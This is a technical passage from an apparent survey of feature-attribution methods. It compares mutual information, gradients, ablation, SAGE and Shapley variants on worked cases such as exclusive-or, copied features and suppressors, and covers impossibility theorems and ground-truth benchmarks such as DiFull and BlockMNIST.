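with all inputs uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The first two columns of numbers below follow from direct integration, and the last two are Yang's.

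| Input | Total variance effect | Mean squared gradient | Total-effect entropy | Yang's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 7.72 | 7.72 | 1.23 | 1.90 |
| $x_2$ | 6.12 | 24.50 | 1.66 | 3.09 |
| $x_3$ | 3.37 | 10.99 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

All three inputs have the same distribution and therefore the same Poincaré constant, so the Poincaré ceilings rank them in the same order as the mean squared gradients: $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_1$. These ceilings are meant to be proxies for the total variance effects, which rank the inputs $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$. Both bounds hold, and the rank correlation between the mean squared gradients and the variance effects is −0.5. Yang's ceiling matches its own target, but that target and variance rank different inputs first. Yang attributes this to the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$, which squaring magnifies and the logarithm compresses.

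The entropy estimate for $x_3$ was 0.97 with a million samples, 0.77 with ten million and 0.61 with a hundred million. The first two exceed 0.66, an upper bound on the true value. Repeated runs barely differed, so their spread did not reveal the error. Some of the mismatches among the 1,000 random functions may therefore come from errors in the reference entropies rather than in the gradients.

Yang also applied the method to a model of river flooding with eight inputs. The entropy index, the variance index and both kinds of ceiling identified the same four inputs as most important. However, Yang could estimate the entropies only after fixing the other four inputs at their means, so the entropy index provided no independent evidence about whether those four mattered.

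Flat regions, which are common in ReLU networks, are a further obstacle. If the output is insensitive to a feature on just 1% of inputs, the logarithm of the gradient is minus infinity there, and so is its average over all inputs. The exponential form of the ceiling is then zero, even though the feature may dominate the output on the other 99%. Mean squared gradients don't have this problem, which is a reason to prefer them for neural networks even though they did worse in Yang's test.

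### Shapley values of mutual information

The Shapley values of mutual information in the linear example, 0.677 and 0.219 nats, came from the distribution of the data alone. A method that queries a trained model can recover exactly these numbers, under conditions that Covert and colleagues set out for SAGE, their global Shapley method. SAGE defines the worth of a set of features as the reduction in average loss that the model achieves with them, compared with using no features at all:

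$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big], \qquad f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The restricted model $f_S$ averages the model's predictions over the missing features, conditional on the ones present. Suppose now that the model is Bayes-optimal, which means that it outputs the true probabilities $p(y\mid x)$, and that the loss is cross-entropy. Averaging the true probabilities over the missing features gives the true probabilities given the remaining ones:

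$$f_S(y\mid x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y\mid X)\mid X_S = x_S\big] = p(y\mid x_S).$$

The average loss of $f_S$ is therefore $H(Y\mid X_S)$, and with no features at all it is $H(Y)$. Subtracting,

$$v_f(S) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X_S) = I(Y;X_S),$$

and the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the set $S$ is $I(Y;X_i\mid X_S)$. The Shapley formula averages these contributions. The same steps work in the linear example if the model outputs a full predictive distribution for $Y$, and they give 0.677 and 0.219.

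When the loss is changed to squared error, Covert and colleagues show that $v_f(S)$ for the ideal regression model is the variance in $Y$ that the features in $S$ explain. The importances in the example then become 4 and 1. The data and the ideal predictor are unchanged, so the difference comes only from the loss.

The derivation also explains how simpler measures are related. Training a new ideal model without $X_i$ raises the cross-entropy by $I(Y;X_i\mid X_{-i})$, the contribution of $X_i$ to the full set of other features. Training a model on $X_i$ alone lowers it by $I(Y;X_i)$, the contribution to the empty set. SAGE averages the contributions to every subset of the other features, including these two. All three measures coincide when each feature contributes the same amount regardless of which others are present. In the example, this holds for explained variance, where all three give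 $X_1$ a score of 4, but not for information, where they give 0.805, 0.549 and 0.677 respectively.

No trained network is Bayes-optimal, so the size of the departure matters. As with probes, cross-entropy is the true uncertainty plus a penalty for error, here the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities lie from the true ones. Writing $D_S$ for the average divergence of the restricted model $f_S$ from $p(y\mid x_S)$, the worth of a set becomes

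$$v_f(S) = I(Y;X_S) + D_\varnothing - D_S.$$

A feature's importance is then its share of the information plus its share of the reduction in the model's error, and the second share can be negative. If a model outputs the same probabilities for everyone, $v_f(S)=0$ for every set $S$, so all its importances are zero, however informative the features are.

A model with a sign error shows how much the measures can then disagree. Suppose the linear data are unchanged but the model is $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$. The mutual information between $X_2$ and $Y$ is still 0.091 nats because it does not depend on the model. The gradient with respect to $X_2$ is −1, the same size as before, and ablating $X_2$ changes the output as much as before. But the squared error of the intact model is now 5, and setting $X_2$ to its mean reduces it to 2, so the SAGE importance of $X_2$ under squared error is −3. The model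 relies on $X_2$, and this increases its error. Loss-based scores such as SAGE measure whether a feature helps the model predict, so an auditor would be wrong here to conclude from a low or negative score that the model does not rely on the feature.

Basu describes a version that keeps the information-theoretic meaning without needing a loss function or an accurate model. It replaces the true label with the class the model predicts, so the value of a feature set is $I(X_S; f(X))$, the information those features carry about the model's prediction. It suits classifiers with a finite number of classes, because the entropy of a continuous output falls to minus infinity as the output becomes constant. Like any mutual information with the output, it measures association.

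Conditional averaging is the hardest requirement to meet in practice because it requires the distribution of any set of features given any other. Covert and colleagues' algorithm uses interventional averaging instead. They call this an undesirable approximation and note that it breaks the link with mutual information, because the restricted versions of an ideal model are then no longer ideal. One advantage of interventional averaging is that a feature the model doesn't use always scores zero.

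The two ways of averaging are identical when features are independent, and SAGE then has both properties. When features are correlated, it can have only one of them, for the same reason that the two Shapley values of neighbourhood differed in the lending model. Gnasso therefore treats the two versions as estimates of different quantities, with the conditional one suited to finding which features carry information about a prediction and the other to finding what an intervention would do. Covert and colleagues point out that if an audit computes SAGE without accounting for the dependence between features, race can score zero in a model that depends on a correlated feature such as zip code.

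## Conditions under which they must disagree

The agreements above required additive effects, independent features, or both. The following three cases, each with two features, remove those conditions. Each case is small enough to solve exactly, so the disagreements come from the measures, not from estimation error.

### Exclusive-or

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair bits, and let the label $Y$ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. This model computes the label perfectly:

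$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2.$$

This is the coin-toss example of synergy, in which all the information is joint:

$$I(X_1;Y) = 0, \qquad I(X_1;Y\mid X_2) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Screening features one at a time by mutual information would discard both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and no model could then beat chance. Ablation instead shows that the model depends on $x_1$, because accuracy falls from 100% to 50% whichever replacement is used. Setting $x_1$ to zero makes the output equal to $x_2$, which matches the label half the time. Setting it to its mean of ½ makes the output ½ for every input, and resampling it makes the output 0 or 1 with equal probability.

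The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $1-2x_2$, which is 1 when $x_2=0$ and −1 when $x_2=1$. Its signed average over the population is zero, like the mutual information. Its average absolute value is 1, in line with ablation.

Scores that depend on a baseline can miss both bits of XOR. With input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the output is 0 at both points. Along the straight line between them, the slope for each bit falls steadily from 1 to −1, so integrated gradients give each bit zero. The Shapley value of each bit is also zero, because adding a bit raises the output by 1 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second. But flipping either bit would change the output. With the population average (½, ½) as the baseline, both methods give each bit −¼.

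### A copied feature

Let $X_1$ be a fair bit that equals the label, let $X_2$ be an exact copy of it, and let the model be $f(x) = x_1$. The model never uses the copy. Its gradient is 1 with respect to $x_1$ and 0 with respect to $x_2$. Zeroing $x_1$ produces errors on half the inputs, and zeroing $x_2$ changes nothing.

Mutual information gives both features the full bit. Conditional mutual information gives both features zero, including the one the model relies on completely, because neither adds any information once you know the other. So neither measure identifies the feature that the model reads.

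When both bits are 1, the output is ½ above its average, and the Shapley values divide that ½ between the bits. The interventional value function assigns all of it to $x_1$. Under the conditional value function, each bit gets ¼, because knowing either one reveals the other. Sundararajan and Najmi give a starker example, in which the model is $y^2$ and both $x$ and $y$ equal 5 on one rare input. The output there is 25, against an average of about 2.5, and the conditional Shapley value assigns half of the difference, 11.25, to $x$, which the model does not read.

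Refining the conditional approach cannot remove this problem. Because $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, the models $f(x) = x_1$ and $g(x) = x_2$ give the same output on every input that occurs. Any measure that depends only on the data and the model's outputs on those data must therefore give them the same score. Finding out which feature a model uses requires evaluating it on an input where $x_1 \neq x_2$, which never occurs. Gradients also depend on such inputs, since they measure how the output changes when one feature moves slightly and its copy stays fixed.

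This is the central question in the long argument over value functions. Sarpong and Commey recount that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional choice for almost every use, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, arguing that impossible inputs cause the interventional choice to give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the decision a catch-22. It also notes that some researchers want to credit features that influence a model only indirectly, through other features. For them, it is a merit that the conditional choice gives a score to a feature the model doesn't read.

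The best evidence for choosing conditional Shapley values comes from a discovery task. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. At each position in the ranked list, conditional Shapley values had recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones. However, this result concerns which genes affect the response, whereas an auditor wants to know which genes the model uses.

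The conditional choice also makes the scores fragile. If the training data serve as the distribution and each of an applicant's feature values is unique in those data, any single feature identifies the applicant's row. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering then gets all the credit, so averaging over orderings gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to their diabetes data had this effect, making the scores of body mass index and sex identical. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

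### A suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a simple case with a suppressor variable. The target $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One sensor records the target plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and another records only the noise, $x_2 = \eta$. The best model subtracts one reading from the other:

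$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z.$$

Suppose one sensor reads $x_1 = z + \eta$, where $z$ is 1 or −1 and $\eta$ is standard normal noise independent of $z$, and a second sensor reads only the noise, $x_2 = \eta$. A model that outputs $x_1 - x_2$ always gets the sign of $z$ right. The mutual information between $x_2$ and $z$ is zero, but the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is −1, as large in magnitude as the gradient with respect to $x_1$. Zeroing $x_2$ leaves $z + \eta$, which has the wrong sign whenever the noise exceeds 1 in the direction opposite to $z$, or on 16% of inputs. Resampling $x_2$ adds a second noise term and raises the error rate to 24%.

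For a reading of $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = -0.5$, $z = 1$ and the interventional Shapley value of each sensor is 0.5. For the conditional Shapley values, $x_2$ contributes 0 when it is added first, because it predicts nothing alone. The expected output given only $x_1$ is $\tanh(0.5) = 0.46$, so $x_2$ contributes 0.54 when it is added second. Averaging the two contributions gives $x_2$ a score of 0.27.

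The table lists the three cases, with Shapley values for the inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, −0.5) measured against the population average.

| Measure | Exclusive-or, either bit | Copy, the one read | Copy, the one unread | Suppressor case, $x_1$ | Suppressor case, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with target (bits) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Conditional mutual information (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.51 |
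| Gradient | 1 or −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Error rate after zeroing | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 16% |
| Shapley value, interventional | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Only the gradient, ablation and the interventional Shapley value are nonzero for exactly the features that the models read.

Wilming and colleagues solve a more general version, in which the two noises are imperfectly correlated. Gradients, permutation (shuffling a feature across the dataset), integrated gradients and both kinds of Shapley value give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the correlation isn't zero. (Their printed formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which can't be right for a linear model. The correct value is the weight times the distance from the baseline, and it leads to the same conclusion.) Keeping only the top-ranked features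 doesn't solve this, since a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The scores that are zero for the suppressor measure association with the output, such as the covariance between a feature and the model's prediction.

### The dispute over suppressors

Researchers disagree about whether $x_2$ should score zero. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, hold that it should. They define a statistical association property, which a method has if every feature it gives a nonzero score is statistically dependent on the target. They regard this property as necessary, though not sufficient, for most of what people want explanations for, including checking a model against expert knowledge, discovering new associations and choosing what to change in the world.

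Their medical example is persuasive. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will subtract the part of the reading that age explains. An attribution method then highlights age, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor or that the model is wrong. An ablation test can't expose the problem, because removing age makes the model worse, which seems to confirm that age matters.

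The argument is strongest for protected attributes. Let $x_2$ be an applicant's age and $x_1$ a test score that age shifts up or down. The model $x_1 - x_2$ puts a large weight on age, but its output is independent of age. If a regulator made the developer delete the age column, the model would have to use $x_1$ alone, which has a correlation of 0.71 with age, so its decisions would then correlate with age. Haufe and colleagues conclude that high importance for a protected attribute doesn't show that the model exploits it to predict the target.

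The reliance view instead starts from what would happen if the input changed. A broken second sensor causes errors on 16% of cases. Anyone who can raise $x_2$ by more than 1 without changing $x_1$ can turn every positive decision into a negative one. Neither danger shows up in the association between $x_2$ and the target, which is zero. The association view also has trouble with exclusive-or. Neither bit alone is associated with the label, so a method with the statistical association property must assign zero to both, even though the two bits together determine the label.

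Researchers on the association side accept parts of this. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper on the same example, lists the features related to the target, $\{x_1\}$, separately from the features influential in the model, $\{x_1, x_2\}$. Haufe and colleagues grant that a developer who wants to prune unused inputs needs the second list, and add that most existing attribution methods aim to produce it.

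Much of the dispute can be resolved by specifying what is changed. If the noise itself changes in the world, both sensor readings change together and the output stays the same, but if someone edits only the $x_2$ column, the output changes. Haufe and colleagues mean the first kind of change when they write of a similar example that the model is invariant to the suppressor. Reliance concerns the second kind, so the model relies on $x_2$.

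Knowing that a model relies on a feature doesn't tell you whether it draws evidence from the feature or uses it to remove noise from another feature. According to *Feature salience* (2026), attributions alone cannot distinguish a watermark that acts purely as a suppressor from one that a model has learned as a shortcut. In deployment, a model that uses one sensor to subtract noise from another remains perfect if the noise disappears from both, whereas a model that has learned a shortcut may fail when the shortcut disappears.

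Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, also start from the data but reach a different rule. They hold that a feature should score zero if and only if it is independent of the target given all the other features. By this rule, the suppressor and both bits of the exclusive-or are important. They treat credit for a feature that merely correlates with a useful one as a false discovery, and SAGE gives such credit under conditional averaging. Exact copies would both score zero under the rule, so they exclude copies by assumption. They study the best possible predictor and use a trained model only as a stand-in for it, so the rule does not determine which features a particular, possibly badly trained, model uses.

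### Causal-context Shapley values

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, try to keep the joint effects that one-at-a-time association misses without crediting suppressors. Their example is a glucose test for diabetes on a patient who has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

In this example, a glucose reading $G$ depends on the grams of carbohydrates eaten at breakfast $C$, whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$, a 15% chance), and noise $U$ with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 125 means a 96% chance of diabetes after 20 grams of carbohydrates but only 3% after 60 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. Ordinary conditional Shapley values therefore give a big breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes.

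The cause is that both breakfast and diabetes affect glucose. They are independent in the population, but they become dependent among patients with the same reading. Statisticians call this collider bias. Martin and Haufe avoid it by observing the feature under study while setting the other features by intervention:

$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)].$$

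The notation $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means that someone fixes the features in $S$ by hand, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The Shapley formula then averages these terms over all sets $S$. A glucose value fixed by hand gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast scores zero. Knowing about breakfast still helps in interpreting the glucose value, but the method counts that benefit toward glucose's score.

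In the sensor example, if the noise that $x_2$ records is a cause of $x_1$, the method assigns 0 to $x_2$ and 0.73 to $x_1$ at the input used in the table. These attributions no longer add up to the change in the prediction, which was 1. An older causal variant, do-Shapley, intervenes on the feature under study as well. In the glucose example, it assigns 0 to every feature, because neither setting a glucose value nor eating a breakfast causes diabetes.

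Martin and Haufe prove that a feature scores zero if the causal graph contains no open path between it and the target. For this to cover every feature unassociated with the target, the graph must be "faithful", meaning that every independence in the data corresponds to such a missing path. Exclusive-or violates that condition because each bit causes the label but is independent of it. The method gives each bit a score of a quarter in absolute value. That seems right, but it means the method lacks the statistical association property in the case that motivates looking beyond single features.

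The measure is hard to apply because it requires a known or estimated causal graph with no hidden common causes, and two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features. A more basic limitation for auditing reliance is that its definition contains the target $Y$ but no trained model. In the copied-feature case, if the label causes $X_1$ and $X_1$ causes its copy, the copy gets ¼ whether or not any model uses it.

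### What attributions reveal about nearby inputs

The disagreements so far have come from correlation and interaction in the data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a negative result that needs neither. It applies to any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and the standard Shapley methods. Completeness, as before, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of one-variable functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

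A user wants to know how the model behaves near an input when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$. Perhaps the output stays flat, or perhaps it rises. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between the two. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The baseline includes values of feature $j$ outside the neighbourhood of interest. A black image or a set of training examples will normally do.
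- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

The proof uses models that depend on feature $j$ alone. Linearity gives the other features zero attribution, and completeness then gives feature $j$ the whole difference between the model's output and its baseline average. The model's behaviour near the input determines the output there but does not constrain the function further away. Changing the function outside this neighbourhood can therefore give the baseline average, and hence the attribution, any value.

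Suppose the construction uses a single baseline point at 0, the input is 1, and we want to know how the model behaves between 0.9 and 1.1. Every one-variable model with $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=1$ gets an attribution of 1, whether it is flat, rises steeply or falls steeply across that range. A model that rises steeply there but has $f(0)=f(1)$ gets an attribution of 0.

Now take a flat model and a steep one with the same attribution $\phi$. Any decision rule must declare "steep" with the same probability, $h(\phi)$, for both. It is right about the flat model with probability $1-h(\phi)$ and about the steep one with probability $h(\phi)$. The two add up to 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. Since Bilodeau and colleagues define a rule's specificity and sensitivity by its worst case over all the models in question,

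$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A Shapley value near zero does not establish that a feature has no effect, but Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that concluded from such values that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. A related result in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) is that completeness contradicts a local version of the requirement that features without effect score zero. If a function is flat around the input but lower at the baseline, no feature has any local effect, yet the attributions must add up to the difference between the two outputs.

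Plain gradients also fail for larger changes to the input, but they work for very small ones, because a smooth function is nearly a straight line at close range and the gradient is the slope of that line. At that scale, a threshold on the gradient perfectly separates flat models from steep ones. The published proposition uses one neighbourhood size for all differentiable models, but this guarantee needs a limit on curvature, because a function can have zero slope at the input and curve sharply just beyond it.

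To examine how often attributions mislead in practice, which a worst-case theorem does not show, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compare the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ with the sign of the slope and conclude that the two differ between a quarter and half of the time. For $n=2$ and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, they differ 30% of the time. However, the statement omits a condition on the baseline's mean. If the baseline is the single point 0.8, which their conditions allow, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

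They also tested trained networks on eight datasets: five tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and sampled 20 test examples. They found the true local behaviour by moving one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range, and asked whether the output rises when the feature rises and whether it varies more with that feature than with 80% of features.

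Integrated gradients and Shapley values did little better than guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better, though not reliably: gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), and LIME (which fits a simple model to the original model's behavior near the input). On the images, every method was close to chance.

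Part of the result on the first question comes from the decision rule. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted a rise in the output when the attribution exceeded a threshold. But for $f(x) = 2x$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of −1, integrated gradients give −2, although raising $x$ raises the output. The attribution is negative because the input lies below the baseline. Dividing it by the input minus the baseline, which is −1, would recover the slope of 2. This may also be why a baseline at each feature's minimum did better than one at its mean, since no input lies below the minimum. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every decision rule. A separate weakness of the image experiments is that they changed single pixels, and few people use an attribution map to ask about one pixel.

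The experiments are therefore weaker evidence than the proof, and the proof is enough for an auditor's purposes. If an auditor knows nothing else about the model, a zero attribution from a complete and linear method does not show that the output would stay the same if the feature changed a little. The auditor can test that directly by querying the model repeatedly.

### Rankings of correlated features

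Everything above concerned one model at a time. The copied-feature case raises a further problem, because training might as easily have produced $g(x)=x_2$ as $f(x)=x_1$. The two are equally accurate, and the gradients rank the features in opposite orders. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is larger.
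- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up.)

Suppose that training can produce one model with a larger attribution for $j$ and another with a larger attribution for $k$. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If it is also stable, it keeps that order for both models. But a faithful ranking must put $k$ above $j$ for the second model, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

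The proof takes four lines, and Caraker and colleagues have checked it in the proof language Lean. The result depends on the Rashomon property, which they show holds when correlated features play interchangeable roles, meaning that swapping the two columns in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the attributions swapped. If the training procedure has no built-in preference between the columns, each of the two features ranks above the other half the time.

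Their main claim, that no ranking can have the three properties "under collinearity" (strong correlation among features), goes further than this argument supports. If $Y = 2X_1 + X_2$ plus noise and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, a linear model trained on enough data will give $X_1$ the larger coefficient every time. Correlation makes the order uncertain when the features' effects are equal, or when there is too little data to tell them apart.

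Those conditions seem to be common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable Shapley rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and on a standard breast cancer dataset one pair of features swapped ranks between training runs 48% of the time. How unevenly a single model divides credit between interchangeable features depends on its type. Lasso may give all the credit to one feature, while random forests split it almost evenly. For gradient-boosted trees, which add small decision trees one after another, an idealised formula gives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the two features' scores, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but the measured ratios were about 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep.

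One remedy is to train many models, average the size of each feature's Shapley values across them, and report a tie between interchangeable features. With 25 or more models, rankings flipped less than 1% of the time. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it suits claims about the whole family of models. But if a bank deploys only one of the 25, income and debt ratio can tie in the average even when that model uses only one of them.

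## Tests on data where the right answer is known

Nobody can tell which features a trained network uses just by reading it, as they could with a formula like $x_1 - x_2$, so there is usually no known right answer for testing an attribution method. Some researchers create one by building the data or the network themselves. They mix a known signal with known noise, paste a cue into some of the images, or remove every connection between part of the input and the output. Then they compare each method's scores with an answer key, the list of features that should score highly.

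Failing such a test is strong evidence against a method, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor because real data contain correlations and interactions that the synthetic data may leave out. The right answer also depends on what the researchers count as "use". If they count only features associated with the label, they exclude suppressors, which are not associated with the label themselves but help a model cancel noise in other features. Counting all features that affect the output includes them. If the right answer is based on the data alone, it may not match what the network learned. Better tests check this by changing the input and measuring how the output changes.

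### Association with the label

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* scores attribution methods by whether they highlight the pixels that are statistically associated with the class. Each 8 × 8-pixel image is the sum of a signal, a distractor and correlated noise. The signal consists of two blobs, in the upper left and lower left, whose signs depend on the class. The distractor consists of blobs in the upper left and upper right, whose strength varies at random regardless of class. Only the signal pixels count as correct. The upper-right pixels are suppressors, meaning that they are not associated with the class but a good classifier uses them to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

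The study generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. It scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pixel from the key is given more importance than a randomly chosen pixel outside it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At the highest signal strength, Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution were close to perfect. LRP and SHAP, a standard approximation to Shapley values, did moderately well. LIME and two permutation measures levelled off at about 0.6. Permutation and LRP gave much more importance to the upper-right blob, which is pure distractor, than to the lower-left blob, which is pure signal.

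The four best-performing methods all measure association, which is also the basis of the answer key. Pattern is the covariance between each pixel and the model's output, and the other three are closely related to it in this linear setting. The test did not include mutual information, but in these data a pixel's mutual information with the label depends only on the size of its correlation with the label, and a correlation score ranked just behind the top four.

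Because the classifiers are linear, their weights show exactly which pixels they use. If we judged the same methods against the weights, their ranking would change. The gradient equals the weights, so it would be right about every pixel. Pattern would be wrong about the upper-right pixels, which it scores near zero although the classifier uses them. So permutation's score of 0.6 is not evidence that it misdescribes the classifier.

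PatternNet and PatternAttribution are also limited as explanations of single predictions. Their maps for individual images closely matched their average map over all images and barely resembled the image being explained, so they mostly describe the whole set of images.

### Regions that cannot affect the output

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele instead designed the network so that the right answer is known. In their DiFull test, four photographs form a 2 × 2 grid, but each passes through the network's convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so the class score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. Any attribution to those three is therefore wrong as a claim about what the score relies on. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, to detect methods that highlight anything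 resembling the class.

Rao and colleagues tested two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, with 2,000 attributions per method. They measured the share of positive attribution that fell inside the correct photograph, which would be a quarter if a method spread its attributions evenly. Plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients had nearly perfect scores, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph does not change the output.

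Two other methods, Grad-CAM and RISE, failed. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients. Averaging discards the information about which photograph mattered, so Grad-CAM credited both photographs of the repeated class. RISE covers random parts of the image and credits whatever was visible when the score was high, so pixels in the wrong photographs got credit for being visible at the same time as pixels in the right one.

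DiFull is an easy test for gradients because any method that differentiates the network correctly will give disconnected regions a score of zero. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure whether the scores inside the correct photograph are right. It can therefore be used to catch false claims that a network uses something, but not to show that a method finds everything the network does use.

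The results were very different on GridPG, an older test in which an ordinary network processes the whole grid at once. The four photographs in the grid show different classes, and the answer key is correct only if the evidence for each class lies inside that class's photograph. Grad-CAM did well on this test, while gradient methods applied to the input pixels did little better than chance.

GridPG's answer key is less reliable. Rao and colleagues show a grid containing two breeds of dog where covering one dog changes the network's score for the other breed. An attribution that credits both dogs is then correct about the network, but GridPG counts it as an error.

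Much of Grad-CAM's lead also came from the layer where researchers usually apply it. There it explains only the last part of the network, where each position already summarises a large area of the image. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were about as good when applied at the same layer. At the input layer of VGG11, blurring the integrated gradients over a wide window made them better than Grad-CAM and raised the rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores from 0.34 to 0.80. Some of the disagreement between these methods was therefore only a difference in how detailed their maps were.

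### A block that carries no signal

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced BlockMNIST, a dataset on which association and ablation largely agree. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in either order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting every pixel of the pattern block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the pattern block as well as the digit.

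Shah and colleagues propose "feature leakage" as the explanation, meaning that the gradient highlights places where the digit appears in other images. To test this, they trained networks on images with the digit always on top, and the gradients then highlighted only the digit.

They also analysed a simplified version mathematically. In its smallest form, each input is a list of ten numbers, nine of which are zero. The other number is one of the first five and is either 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. They proved that at least one of the classifiers that separate the two classes by the widest margin has a gradient that is the same size for each of the first five numbers and zero for the last five. On these inputs, this classifier in effect adds up the first five numbers.

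For the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, …), the gradient is the same for the first number as for the second. The second number is already zero, so zeroing it changes nothing, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline assign it zero attribution. Resampling it from another input can change the output, because one time in ten the new value is −1, which cancels the 1 and leaves the classifier undecided. The gradient is therefore misleading about which number decided this prediction, but it correctly indicates that the classifier uses the second number.

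On the images themselves, other methods had the same problem as plain gradients. Integrated gradients, LRP, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass) and occlusion all highlighted the pattern block. Since occlusion highlighted it, covering patches of the block must have changed the class score, even though blanking the whole block almost never changed the predicted class. Whether an ordinary network "uses" the block therefore depends partly on whether the researcher measures the class score or the predicted class.

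The gradients of robust networks, which are trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the input, instead highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern. Shah and colleagues found a similar contrast on photographs, where the right answer wasn't known. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest, and trained a new network on what remained. With gradients from ordinary ResNets on two photograph collections, the new networks did better on the smallest-gradient pixels when less than 40% of the pixels were kept. With gradients from robust networks, they did better on the largest-gradient pixels.

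The photograph test measures how much a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, but the original network may have relied on different information. When Shah and colleagues skipped the retraining, the results varied between architectures. An auditor also can't fix an existing network's gradients by making it robust, because that requires training a different network, and the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images.

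### Contributions and relevance in tables

It is hard to specify how much each pixel in an image should contribute. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) instead used simulated tables where the outcome is the sum of a separate effect from each feature, plus noise, so each feature's true contribution in each row is known. They trained 200 networks per setting on 12 features and correlated the attributions with the true contributions across 1,000 test rows.

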